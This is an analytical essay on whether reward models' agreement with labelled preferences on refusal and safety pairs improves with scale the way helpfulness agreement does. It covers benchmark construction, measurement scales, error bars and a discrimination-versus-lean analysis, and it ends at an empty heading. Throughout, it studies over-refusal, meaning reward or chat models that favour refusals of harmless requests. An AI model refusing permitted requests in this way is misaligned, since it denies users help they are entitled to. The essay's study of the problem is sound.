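# Does agreement with preferences on safety and refusal pairs scale like agreement on helpfulness?

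## Preference pairs, reward models and what the safety subsets contain

Developers tune chat models on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People cannot judge every answer a model might produce, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited number of judgements and use it to score other answers. Researchers test reward models on pairs of answers they have already labelled. The better answer in some pairs depends on which one is correct or follows the instructions, and in others on whether the chat model should have answered at all. Accuracy on refusal pairs does not necessarily improve with model size or further tuning the way accuracy on the other pairs does.

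A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and the other worse (the rejected answer). Preference agreement is the share of pairs on which a model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. The table shows three invented pairs.

| Kind of pair | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should-refuse | How can I read my sister's private messages without her finding out? | A short refusal that suggests talking to her | Steps for hiding tracking software on her phone |
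| Should-respond | How do I shoot a wedding in a dark church? | Advice on lenses and shutter speeds | An apology for being unable to help with violence |
| Helpfulness | In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 1991 |

The question about the wedding looks harmful but is harmless, so declining it is over-refusal. Some models lean towards refusal, meaning they tend to score refusals above answers whatever the prompt. This tendency leads them to rank the pair about the sister correctly and the pair about the wedding wrongly.

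### From two answers to a score

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual construction. Developers copy a language model, replace its last layers with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on preference pairs. The number is the reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two rewards into the probability that a person would choose the first answer:

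$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

When the two answers have equal rewards, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

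The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself and does not mean "safe". Preference agreement also ignores the size of the difference and records only which reward is higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three sentences about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with one word made wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one. Ranking the correct sentence above the short wrong one counts as a full success, although a gap of 0.01 amounts to a probability barely above one half. The comparison with the longer wrong sentence counts as a failure because the correct sentence scored lower.

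Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to raise the expected reward while keeping the chat model $\pi$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before preference tuning. A constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the distance. The best possible chat model under this aim is

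$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ takes too much compute to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore put the first term directly into the Bradley-Terry loss and tune the chat model itself.

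After tuning, the chat model can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward is higher for the answer whose probability has grown by the larger factor. If tuning makes a refusal ten times as probable and a compliant answer twice as probable, the refusal gets the higher reward, even if the compliant answer is still more likely. This calculation needs the reference model, which supplies the probabilities from before tuning. When Liu and colleagues left it out and compared plain probabilities, the accuracy of four DPO models fell by 6 to 14 points.

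An AI judge is a language model that states in text which answer is better, rather than outputting a reward. A researcher gives it the prompt, the answers and written instructions, and it sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran their judges in two ways, asking either for the best of four answers or for a separate mark from 1 to 10 for each, and reported the better result. With separate marks, the judges often gave several answers the same number, so the researchers had to split the credit.

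A judge that is itself a chat model with safety training may decline to judge safety pairs, a problem that reward models do not have. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that judges sometimes returned neutral verdicts on harmful material. The judge's instructions also matter a good deal. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) contains separate instructions for should-refuse pairs, which state that the prompt is unsafe and requires a refusal, and for should-respond pairs, which state that the prompt is safe. A judge with these instructions does not have to work out whether the prompt is harmful, so its accuracy is hardly comparable with that of a reward model given only the prompt and the answers.

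### What the safety subsets contain

A safety subset is the part of a benchmark whose prompts are harmful or look harmful. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote an early example for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It has about fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (hence "HHH") and a further group labelled "other". Their notion of harmlessness includes politely refusing to assist with dangerous acts, but it also covers offensive language and care with sensitive advice, so not every harmlessness pair compares a refusal with compliance. They tested plain language models by measuring how much more probable the question made each answer, $\log[P(a \mid q)/P(a)]$. They did not try to separate alignment from general ability, so a larger model can do better on the set simply by being more capable. MERA, a Russian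 collection of language model tests, has a translated version with only 58 harmlessness items, so one item moves the score by 1.7 points.

RewardBench, a benchmark from Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, has 740 safety pairs. In 200 of them, the prompts ask for dangerous or offensive material. The chosen answers are refusals by GPT-3.5, and the rejected ones are harmful texts from an uncensored version of the small model Mistral 7B, which the researchers checked by hand. Another 136 prompts come from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that responsible models should decline. The remaining 404 come from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. Of these, 154 are harmful and 250 are harmless but contain alarming words. Several chat models wrote the answers to the XSTest prompts. When no model had refused a harmless prompt, the researchers inserted a stock apology as the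 refusal. They dropped 46 harmful prompts because no model had complied, and these may well have been among the most clear-cut cases.

That makes 490 should-refuse pairs and 250 should-respond pairs. A model that always scored the refusal higher would get 66% of all the pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing, without distinguishing one prompt from another.

The published averages favour such a model even more. Lambert and colleagues describe the safety score as an average weighted by the number of prompts, but their printed figures do not match the stated counts. For the chat model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, weighting the five subset scores by those counts gives 71.2%, while the printed score is 76.3%. Swapping the two XSTest counts, so that the harmful prompts number 250 and the harmless ones 154, reproduces the printed score and the other seven averages in that comparison. With the swapped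 counts, a model that always favoured refusals would score 79%.

RM-Bench draws its 441 safety prompts from the same three sources, so good results on both benchmarks are not independent evidence. It separates the prompts into 284 harmful ones that a model should refuse and 157 harmless ones that it should answer. GPT-4o wrote both the answers and the refusals for the harmless prompts, with an instruction to be over-cautious in the refusals. For the harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model may be responding to which model wrote the text as well as to its content.

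Each answer in RM-Bench has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing each chosen version with each rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt (*AdaJudge*, 2026). This control for length is especially useful for safety pairs, because refusals are usually short and many reward models give higher scores to long answers. Without it, a bias towards length could be mistaken for a preference for compliance.

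The harmlessness half of RMB has 7,064 pairs on 1,021 prompts, mostly from real conversations, in twelve categories such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Zhou and colleagues kept only prompts to which a weak model had given an unsafe answer. They then collected answers from a range of chat models, and GPT-4 scored each from 1 to 5 against criteria it had written for that prompt. Two answers form a pair if their scores differ, but by less than 2.5, which excludes the most obvious contrasts. Many pairs therefore compare a harmless answer with a better one, such as a curt refusal with a caring reply to a prompt about self-harm. People agreed with GPT-4's choice on 78% of a sample of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model's score on RMB therefore primarily measures its agreement with GPT-4. RMB has no should-respond pairs, because all the prompts are attempts to get harmful output.

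RewardBench 2 has 450 safety items, with prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline in whole or in part. Each item has one answer that correctly withholds compliance and three that comply. The reward model must score the correct answer highest, which random scoring would do 25% of the time. GPT-4o judged whether answers complied, using separate criteria for each category, and Malik and colleagues checked half of the items by hand. They left out categories on which developers disagree, such as requests that treat the model as a person. Most recent models refused correctly without difficulty, so the researchers had to use weak or uncensored models, and instructions that break a model's safeguards, to get enough bad answers.

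The four-way format gives lower scores than pairs would. If a model won each of the three comparisons independently, 90% on the items would correspond to about 97% on pairs. A more serious limitation is that the correct answer is always the cautious one, so the items largely don't test for over-refusal, and a model extremely biased towards refusal could get full marks.

| Benchmark | Safety items | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Score if refusals always win |
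|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 740 pairs | 490 | 250 | 66% by the stated counts |
| RM-Bench | 441 prompts, nine comparisons each | 284 | 157 | 64% if every prompt counts equally |
| RMB | 7,064 pairs | 1,021 | none | Unclear, as both answers may be refusals |
| RewardBench 2 | 450 sets of four answers | 450 | none | 100% |

Developers build training data in much the same way. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on an open model, describes pairs in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one on harmful prompts, and a normal answer is preferred to a refusal on safe prompts. Nvidia used templates to produce the refusals and some of the unsafe answers. A reward model trained on such pairs may do well on a benchmark partly because the benchmark's pairs were built in a similar way. *WildReward* (2026) instead starts from real conversations and uses a language model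 to sort refusals into correct and false, presumably because a user's annoyance at a correct refusal would otherwise count against that refusal.

### How errors reach the chat model

In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nothing in this loop corrects the reward model, so if it gives a high score to the apology in the wedding example or to the tracking instructions, the chat model learns to write similar answers. Some researchers add a safeguard. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores, one from a reward model that encourages helpful answers and one from an AI judge that checks only for refusals.

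It is less certain how closely a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the behaviour of the finished chat model. Askell and colleagues expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on seven tasks, none of which tested refusal. With full reinforcement learning, all but the weakest reward models gave similar results, provided that the reward model and chat model started from the same model and their training prompts matched. Results dropped sharply when the two started from different tuned versions of the same Llama base model, or when the reward model was trained on a different collection of prompts. Liu and colleagues included XSTest, which tests refusal, but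 they had only four reward models, and the correlation of 0.55 they found across all tasks was not statistically significant. The concern about errors on safety pairs is based more on how the training works than on measurements of this kind.

### The question in exact terms

"Scaling" can mean making the model larger, training it on more preference pairs, starting from a later stage of tuning (such as a finished chat model instead of a raw language model), or letting an AI judge reason for longer before its verdict. These changes may have different effects. For example, more safety data could strengthen a model's preference for refusals, which would raise agreement on should-refuse pairs and lower it on should-respond pairs, leaving the combined score unchanged.

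The answer also depends on which helpfulness pairs are used for comparison. The easiest chat pairs in RewardBench compare responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and leave reward models of any size little room to improve. The two responses in its code pairs often differ by one or two tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Agreement on safety could appear to scale faster than agreement on helpfulness when compared with one of these subsets, and more slowly when compared with the other.

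Comparing models that differ in only one of these respects would settle the question. The comparison would need to show whether agreement on should-refuse pairs and on should-respond pairs, counted separately, rises as much as agreement on a named set of helpfulness pairs.

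## How to tell whether two kinds of accuracy grow at different rates

Whether one kind of accuracy rises as much as another depends on the measure used. Suppose that a small reward model gets 60% of helpfulness pairs and 90% of safety pairs right, and a larger one gets 70% and 93%. The table shows these gains on four measures.

| Yardstick | Helpfulness pairs, 60% to 70% | Safety pairs, 90% to 93% |
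|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +3 |
| Log-odds | +0.44 | +0.39 |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 30% |
| $z$ | +0.27 | +0.19 |

In percentage points, the gain on helpfulness pairs is more than three times the gain on safety pairs. The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ are $\log[p/(1-p)]$, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio rises by about half on both kinds of pairs, from 1.5 to 2.3 on helpfulness and from 9 to 13.3 on safety, so the gains in log-odds are close. The share of errors removed is slightly larger on safety. The last row uses $z(p)$, the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. On this measure the helpfulness gain is again larger, but by much less than in percentage points.

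The best scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points measure how many more pairs the model ranks correctly, which matters to a developer who will train on its rankings. Log-odds and $z$ are better for judging whether the model's underlying ability has improved by a similar amount on both kinds of pairs, because a gain of three points is harder to achieve at 90% than at 60%. Log-odds also fit the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the log-odds of preferring the first answer equal the difference between the two rewards. But accuracy ignores the size of that difference, so the formula doesn't make log-odds the correct scale for accuracy.

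Whether two kinds of accuracy grow at different rates can depend on the scale used to measure them. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, a paper on statistical models of memory, compares a rise from 0.55 to 0.65 with one from 0.85 to 0.95. Both are rises of 10 points, but on the $z$ scale they are 0.26 and 0.61. Statisticians call it an interaction when an effect is larger in one condition than in another, and they call the interaction removable if a change of scale can make it disappear. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* names yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor and a ceiling as cases where this happens, and preference agreement has both features. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that a change of scale can also create an apparent interaction between two factors that add up on the original scale.

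Some differences between trends hold on any measurement scale that keeps values in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Rescaling cannot turn the fall into a rise. Similarly, if accuracy on safety pairs fell with model size while accuracy on helpfulness pairs rose, the two trends would differ on every such scale. The comparison also holds when one gain contains the other. A rise from 60% to 80% is larger than one from 65% to 75% on any of these scales because it includes the whole of the smaller rise. When both accuracies rise from very different starting points, as in the table, which gain is larger depends on the scale.

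### Floors and ceilings

Gains on pairs and on RewardBench 2's sets of four are not comparable without a correction for chance, because random guessing gets 50% of pairs right but 25% of sets of four. A rough correction is to subtract chance accuracy from the measured accuracy, then divide by 100% minus chance accuracy. By this measure, 75% on pairs and 62.5% on sets of four are both halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

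A reward model can also score well below chance. Lambert and colleagues found that the reward model UltraRM-13B ranked the refusal higher on only 18% of the pairs with dangerous prompts. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so the model must have been scoring harmful answers higher for some other reason, such as their length or detail. If a later version scored 50%, the 32-point rise could come entirely from losing that bias.

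Accuracy gains shrink near 100% even when the underlying progress is steady. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, expresses measures like preference agreement as $A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$, where $Z_s$ is a continuous score for a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the threshold for success. For a preference pair, $Z_s$ is the difference between the two rewards, and $\tau$ is zero. If the differences follow a normal curve and each tenfold increase in model size raises their average by half a standard deviation, accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 69%, 84%, 93% and then 98%. Helpfulness pairs that start at 50% would therefore gain 34 points over the next two increases in size, while safety pairs that start at 84% would gain 14, even though the average difference rises equally for both.

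The same book describes how an average over easy and hard items can hide the trend in each. For example, in a hypothetical safety subset, four fifths of the pairs are so easy that every model gets them right, and a small model gets half of the rest right by chance, for a score of 90%. A larger model that gets 65% of the hard pairs right scores 93%. The overall score rises by only three points, although accuracy rises by 15 points on the hard pairs, the only ones that can separate the two models.

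Ceilings can mislead statistical tests as well. The simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods* compare two groups whose scores increasingly pile up at one end of the scale. The measured difference shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows, until equivalence tests support the conclusion that the groups are the same. Two reward models that both score 99% on an easy subset may therefore differ a good deal on harder prompts.

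Wrong labels lower the accuracy that a reward model can reach by always preferring the better answer. If 5% of the safety labels are wrong, that limit is 95%. The rise from 90% to 93% then removes three of the five points of error that better judgement could remove (60%), compared with three of ten (30%) when every label is right. People also disagree about which labels are wrong. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that a measured improvement with scale holds only for the people whose judgements the metric reflects. For example, when a reward model learns to prefer more cautious answers, its accuracy rises on labels from people who want caution and falls on labels from people who do not.

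### Accuracy and loss

A continuous measure such as the Bradley-Terry loss avoids the threshold, but it also depends on how confident the reward model is, so it can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, if a reward model is right on 90 of 100 pairs, with the same gap between the two rewards on every pair, doubling the gap can change the loss but leaves accuracy at 90%.

| Gap between the rewards | Accuracy | Average loss |
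|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.42 |

With a gap of 0.5, the model is less confident than its accuracy justifies. A gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, close to the model's 90% accuracy, and the loss is near its minimum. Raising the gap to 4 corresponds to 98% confidence, and adds more loss on the ten wrong pairs than it removes on the 90 right ones. A few confident errors can make up most of the average loss. One wrong pair with a gap of 8 adds as much loss as 63 correct pairs with a gap of 2, and this is a particular problem if the wrong pair's label is disputed.

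This also happens in ordinary training. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that image classifiers' loss on test images rose markedly towards the end of training, largely because the networks became more confident in their mistakes. Stopping earlier gave probabilities that better matched how often the networks were right, but the networks also made more errors. A researcher who plotted loss would choose a different stopping point from one who plotted accuracy, and the two might also disagree about which kind of pair was still improving.

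A continuous measure does not always produce a smooth curve either. One explanation for sudden jumps in ability as language models grow is that accuracy makes gradual progress look abrupt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice exams by replacing accuracy with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve at about the same point in training. A difference between safety and helpfulness is therefore better evidence if it appears in both accuracy and loss than if it appears in only one.

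### How much of a gain could be chance

A benchmark's pairs are a sample from the many that its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to allow for this. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points on RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, but 2.4 points on the 154 should-refuse pairs from XSTest.

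The error of a gain depends on how far the two models agree about which pairs are easy:

$$SE_{B-A} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results across the preference pairs. Published tables rarely give it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on many benchmarks the error of the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the error of a single score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Those benchmarks test language models on tasks such as programming and mathematics, so 0.5 is only a reasonable guess for reward models.

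Comparing a gain on helpfulness pairs with a gain on safety pairs adds a further error. The two sets contain different pairs, so nothing cancels:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{helpfulness gain}}^2 + SE_{\text{safety gain}}^2}$$

Suppose the invented gains came from RewardBench's 456 hard chat pairs and its 740 safety pairs. Wang's rule gives errors of 2.2 and 1.0 points for the two gains. The 7-point gap between them has an error of 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In log-odds, however, the gap is 0.05 with an error of 0.16, so the same results show no clear difference.

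The two gains show no clear difference in log-odds, but they could still differ substantially. The 95% range for the gap between them runs from about −0.27 to +0.37, and each gain was only about 0.4, so one kind of accuracy could be growing several times as fast as the other. A researcher would need about 3,400 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2, and most safety subsets contain far fewer.

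A large number of pairs can also make an accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. RMB has 7,064 harmlessness pairs but only 1,021 prompts, and a reward model that misjudges a prompt will probably get several of its pairs wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping. On three question-answering benchmarks, they were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as ordinary standard errors. RM-Bench also needs them because it has nine comparisons per prompt.

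The usual formula for standard error also fails near 100% accuracy. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B got all 154 of XSTest's should-refuse pairs right, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated small benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and has a width above zero even when every answer is right. For ArmoRM, it runs from 97.6% to 100%. They also advise treating each part of a benchmark separately, since questions from different sources don't form a uniform sample.

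An AI judge may give a different verdict when asked again. If each verdict comes from a single run, the standard error already includes this noise. Wang found that, in comparisons between two models, this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated judgements reduces it. The standard error does not include variation between training runs. A trained reward model always gives the same text the same score, but retraining it on the same data with a different random seed would change its scores. If a study trains only one reward model at each size, part of the difference between two sizes may come from this variation.

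### Discrimination and lean

Safety pairs add a difficulty beyond the choice of measure, because a change in accuracy can have two different causes. A reward model may get better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may simply favour refusals more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can separate the two.

Let $D$ be the refusal's reward minus the compliant answer's reward. When $D$ is above zero, the refusal wins. That is correct for a should-refuse pair and an error for a should-respond pair. Suppose $D$ follows a normal curve with average $\mu_R$ on should-refuse pairs and $\mu_A$ on should-respond pairs, and with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on both. The two accuracies are then

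$$a_{\text{refuse}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_R}{\sigma}\right) \qquad a_{\text{respond}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_A}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. Applying $z$, which reverses $\Phi$, gives two quantities:

$$\text{discrimination} = z(a_{\text{refuse}}) + z(a_{\text{respond}}) = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_A}{\sigma}$$

$$\text{lean towards refusal} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(a_{\text{refuse}}) - z(a_{\text{respond}})\big] = \frac{\mu_R + \mu_A}{2\sigma}$$

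Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations. The lean is the position of their midpoint. A positive lean means the reward model favours refusals overall, and a negative lean means it favours compliance.

Lambert and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they published the accuracies needed for it. They report that some reward models prefer refusals for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones, some tend to prefer refusals whatever the prompt, and some tend to prefer compliance. The table gives the results of the two formulas for one model of each type, using the 154 should-refuse and 250 should-respond pairs from XSTest. Standard errors are in brackets.

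| Reward model | Should-refuse accuracy | Should-respond accuracy | Discrimination | Lean | Accuracy on both kinds with no lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% | 3.47 (0.25) | +0.21 (0.12) | 96% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% | 0.65 (0.14) | +0.54 (0.07) | 63% |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 94.8% | 2.04 (0.17) | −0.60 (0.08) | 85% |

Starling separates the prompts well, and its lean is small enough to be chance. Qwen's two accuracies mean that it preferred the refusal on 80.5% of harmful prompts and 58.4% of harmless ones, so whether a prompt was harmful made fairly little difference. UltraRM separates harmful from harmless prompts much better than Qwen does on these pairs, although Lambert and colleagues cite it as a model focused on helpfulness "without a strong notion of safety". Its low should-refuse accuracy comes from its strong lean towards compliance.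 Qwen nevertheless has the higher overall safety score on RewardBench, at 76.3% compared with 54.3% for UltraRM.

Using a different set of harmful prompts reverses the order of the two models. On RewardBench's 100 dangerous prompts, UltraRM scores 18% and Qwen 93%. Combined with the same should-respond accuracies, these figures give a discrimination of 0.71 for UltraRM and 1.26 for Qwen. The XSTest figures are more suitable because XSTest pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording. Even on XSTest, a reward model that gives low scores to the stock apologies inserted for some harmless prompts would get those pairs right without using the prompt.

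The formulas also assume normal distributions with equal spreads, which a table of accuracies cannot test. Lambert and colleagues report that few reward models have normally distributed scores on their benchmark, though the differences between scores may be closer to normal. Unequal spreads distort the split. For example, if the averages are +1 and −1 but the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the accuracies are 84% and 69%, and the formula gives a lean of +0.25 although the midpoint is zero. The lean may also be unrelated to safety, since a general preference for long answers would look like a lean towards compliance.

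Researchers who have the rewards themselves can avoid assuming a normal curve. They can pair every harmful prompt with every harmless one and compute the share of pairs in which $D$ is larger for the harmful prompt. This share, the area under the ROC curve, is 50% for a reward model that cannot tell the prompts apart, and adding a constant to every $D$ does not change it. Under the normal assumption, it equals $\Phi(\text{discrimination}/\sqrt{2})$, or about 99% for Starling, 93% for UltraRM and 68% for Qwen.

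Very high accuracies need a correction because $z(1)$ is infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of successes and 1 to the number of pairs. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses it in a study of whether chat models can predict their own refusals. With this correction, a perfect score on XSTest's pairs gives a discrimination of 5.6, so this measure also has a ceiling, which depends on the number of pairs in the test.

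Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same split to 13 chat models, counting actual refusals instead of comparing rewards. Their measure of bias, the criterion, is the lean with its sign reversed. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Changing the instructions from answering directly to refusing unsafe requests moved the average lean from −0.55 to −0.30, and the lean moved in that direction in all 13 models. More specific instructions also increased the tendency to refuse, while average discrimination stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Discrimination varied mainly between models. The absolute values are less certain, because the three most advanced models answered at most 30 requests each. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted clarifying questions as non-refusals,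 although their judge had labelled them separately.

Another way to detect a change in lean is to look at each kind of prompt separately. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for chat models that accept images. It counts the requests a model refuses only with a blank image and those it refuses only without one, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. If the ratio moves in the same direction for harmful and harmless requests, the model's tendency to refuse has changed. This conclusion does not depend on assuming a normal curve.

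Model size and tuning could affect discrimination and lean differently in reward models as well. Suppose a reward model starts with a discrimination of 2.0 and no lean, so that it gets 84.1% of both kinds of pair right. A larger version, tuned on more refusals, has a discrimination of 2.6 and a lean of +0.8 toward refusal. It gets 98.2% of should-refuse pairs and 69.1% of should-respond pairs right, and their average falls slightly, to 83.7%. The larger model separates the prompts better but favors refusals too strongly, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that it had learned nothing about safety.

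The average can also rise without any improvement in discrimination. If UltraRM kept its discrimination of 2.04 and its lean changed from −0.60 to +0.60, its two accuracies would swap. On RewardBench's mix of 490 should-refuse and 250 should-respond pairs, its score would rise from 76% to 85%, assuming those accuracies held across all pairs of each kind.

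## Experiments that change the size of the reward model

The most direct way to measure the effect of size is to train small and large reward models on the same preference pairs and compare their accuracy on each kind of pair. In the experiments that report safety separately, accuracy on safety pairs rises clearly up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Between 8 and 70 billion, accuracy on questions of fact keeps rising, while most of the safety results stay level, fall slightly or depend on the training data. Standard errors are in brackets and, unless stated otherwise, assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results.

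### Seven sizes trained on crowdworkers' choices

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models of seven sizes at Anthropic, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, the researchers asked the workers to seek help with a task and pick the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, they asked the workers to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. The main dataset has about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

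On the mixture of both, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size, so each fourfold increase added about the same number of points. For reward models trained on helpfulness alone, Bai and colleagues give a formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^4}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, quadrupling the model's size adds about one point, as does doubling the data, and going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters adds about six. Noisy labels probably limit this last gain, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of the comparisons they checked.

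The paper has no such formula for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy grew more predictably when they trained on helpfulness alone, probably because the harmlessness conversations were so different from the rest. Accuracy also grew irregularly on a dataset of text summaries, with abrupt changes between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to safety. The study shows that size helps on the mixture, but not whether it helps equally on helpfulness and harmlessness.

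Their experiments with the data mixture are more informative about safety. They built training sets of 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness data from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. Reward models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other. This is an extreme case of bias toward one kind of answer. A model that has learned to prefer whichever answer does more of what the user asks will usually choose wrongly when the user asks for something harmful.

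When Bai and colleagues made errors on harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data learns to identify the kind of prompt and apply the matching standard, and that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. They did not test this on harmless prompts that look harmful, which would have been the hardest cases.

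### Tülu 2 and Qwen1.5

Lambert and colleagues scored chat models that developers had tuned with DPO and released in several sizes. For Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs was 73.3% at 7 billion parameters, 78.2% at 13 billion and 83.9% at 70 billion. Accuracy on the reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code, was 71.8%, 73.2% and 74.1%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 10.6 points (1.5) on safety and 2.3 (1.3) on reasoning. Because the two started at nearly the same accuracy, the comparison is similar in log-odds, where the gains are 0.64 and 0.12.

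This is the best evidence that agreement on safety pairs can grow faster than agreement on other pairs. But a model that always preferred refusals would score 79% on the published safety average, so a growing preference for refusals could account for much of the rise.

Qwen1.5, a family of chat models from Alibaba, shows no such rise. Its safety scores were 74.8% at 7 billion parameters, 76.3% at 14 billion and 72.0% at 72 billion. The drop of 2.8 points (1.6) from 7 to 72 billion could be chance, but a true gain as large as Tülu's is very unlikely.

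Part of the disagreement may come from DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how much tuning changed each answer's probability. If a large model already refused harmful requests before preference tuning, tuning may have changed those probabilities very little. Its implicit reward could then rank refusal pairs poorly even though the chat model refuses reliably. Reward models that output a score directly do not have this problem.

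### From 8 to 70 billion parameters on RewardBench 2

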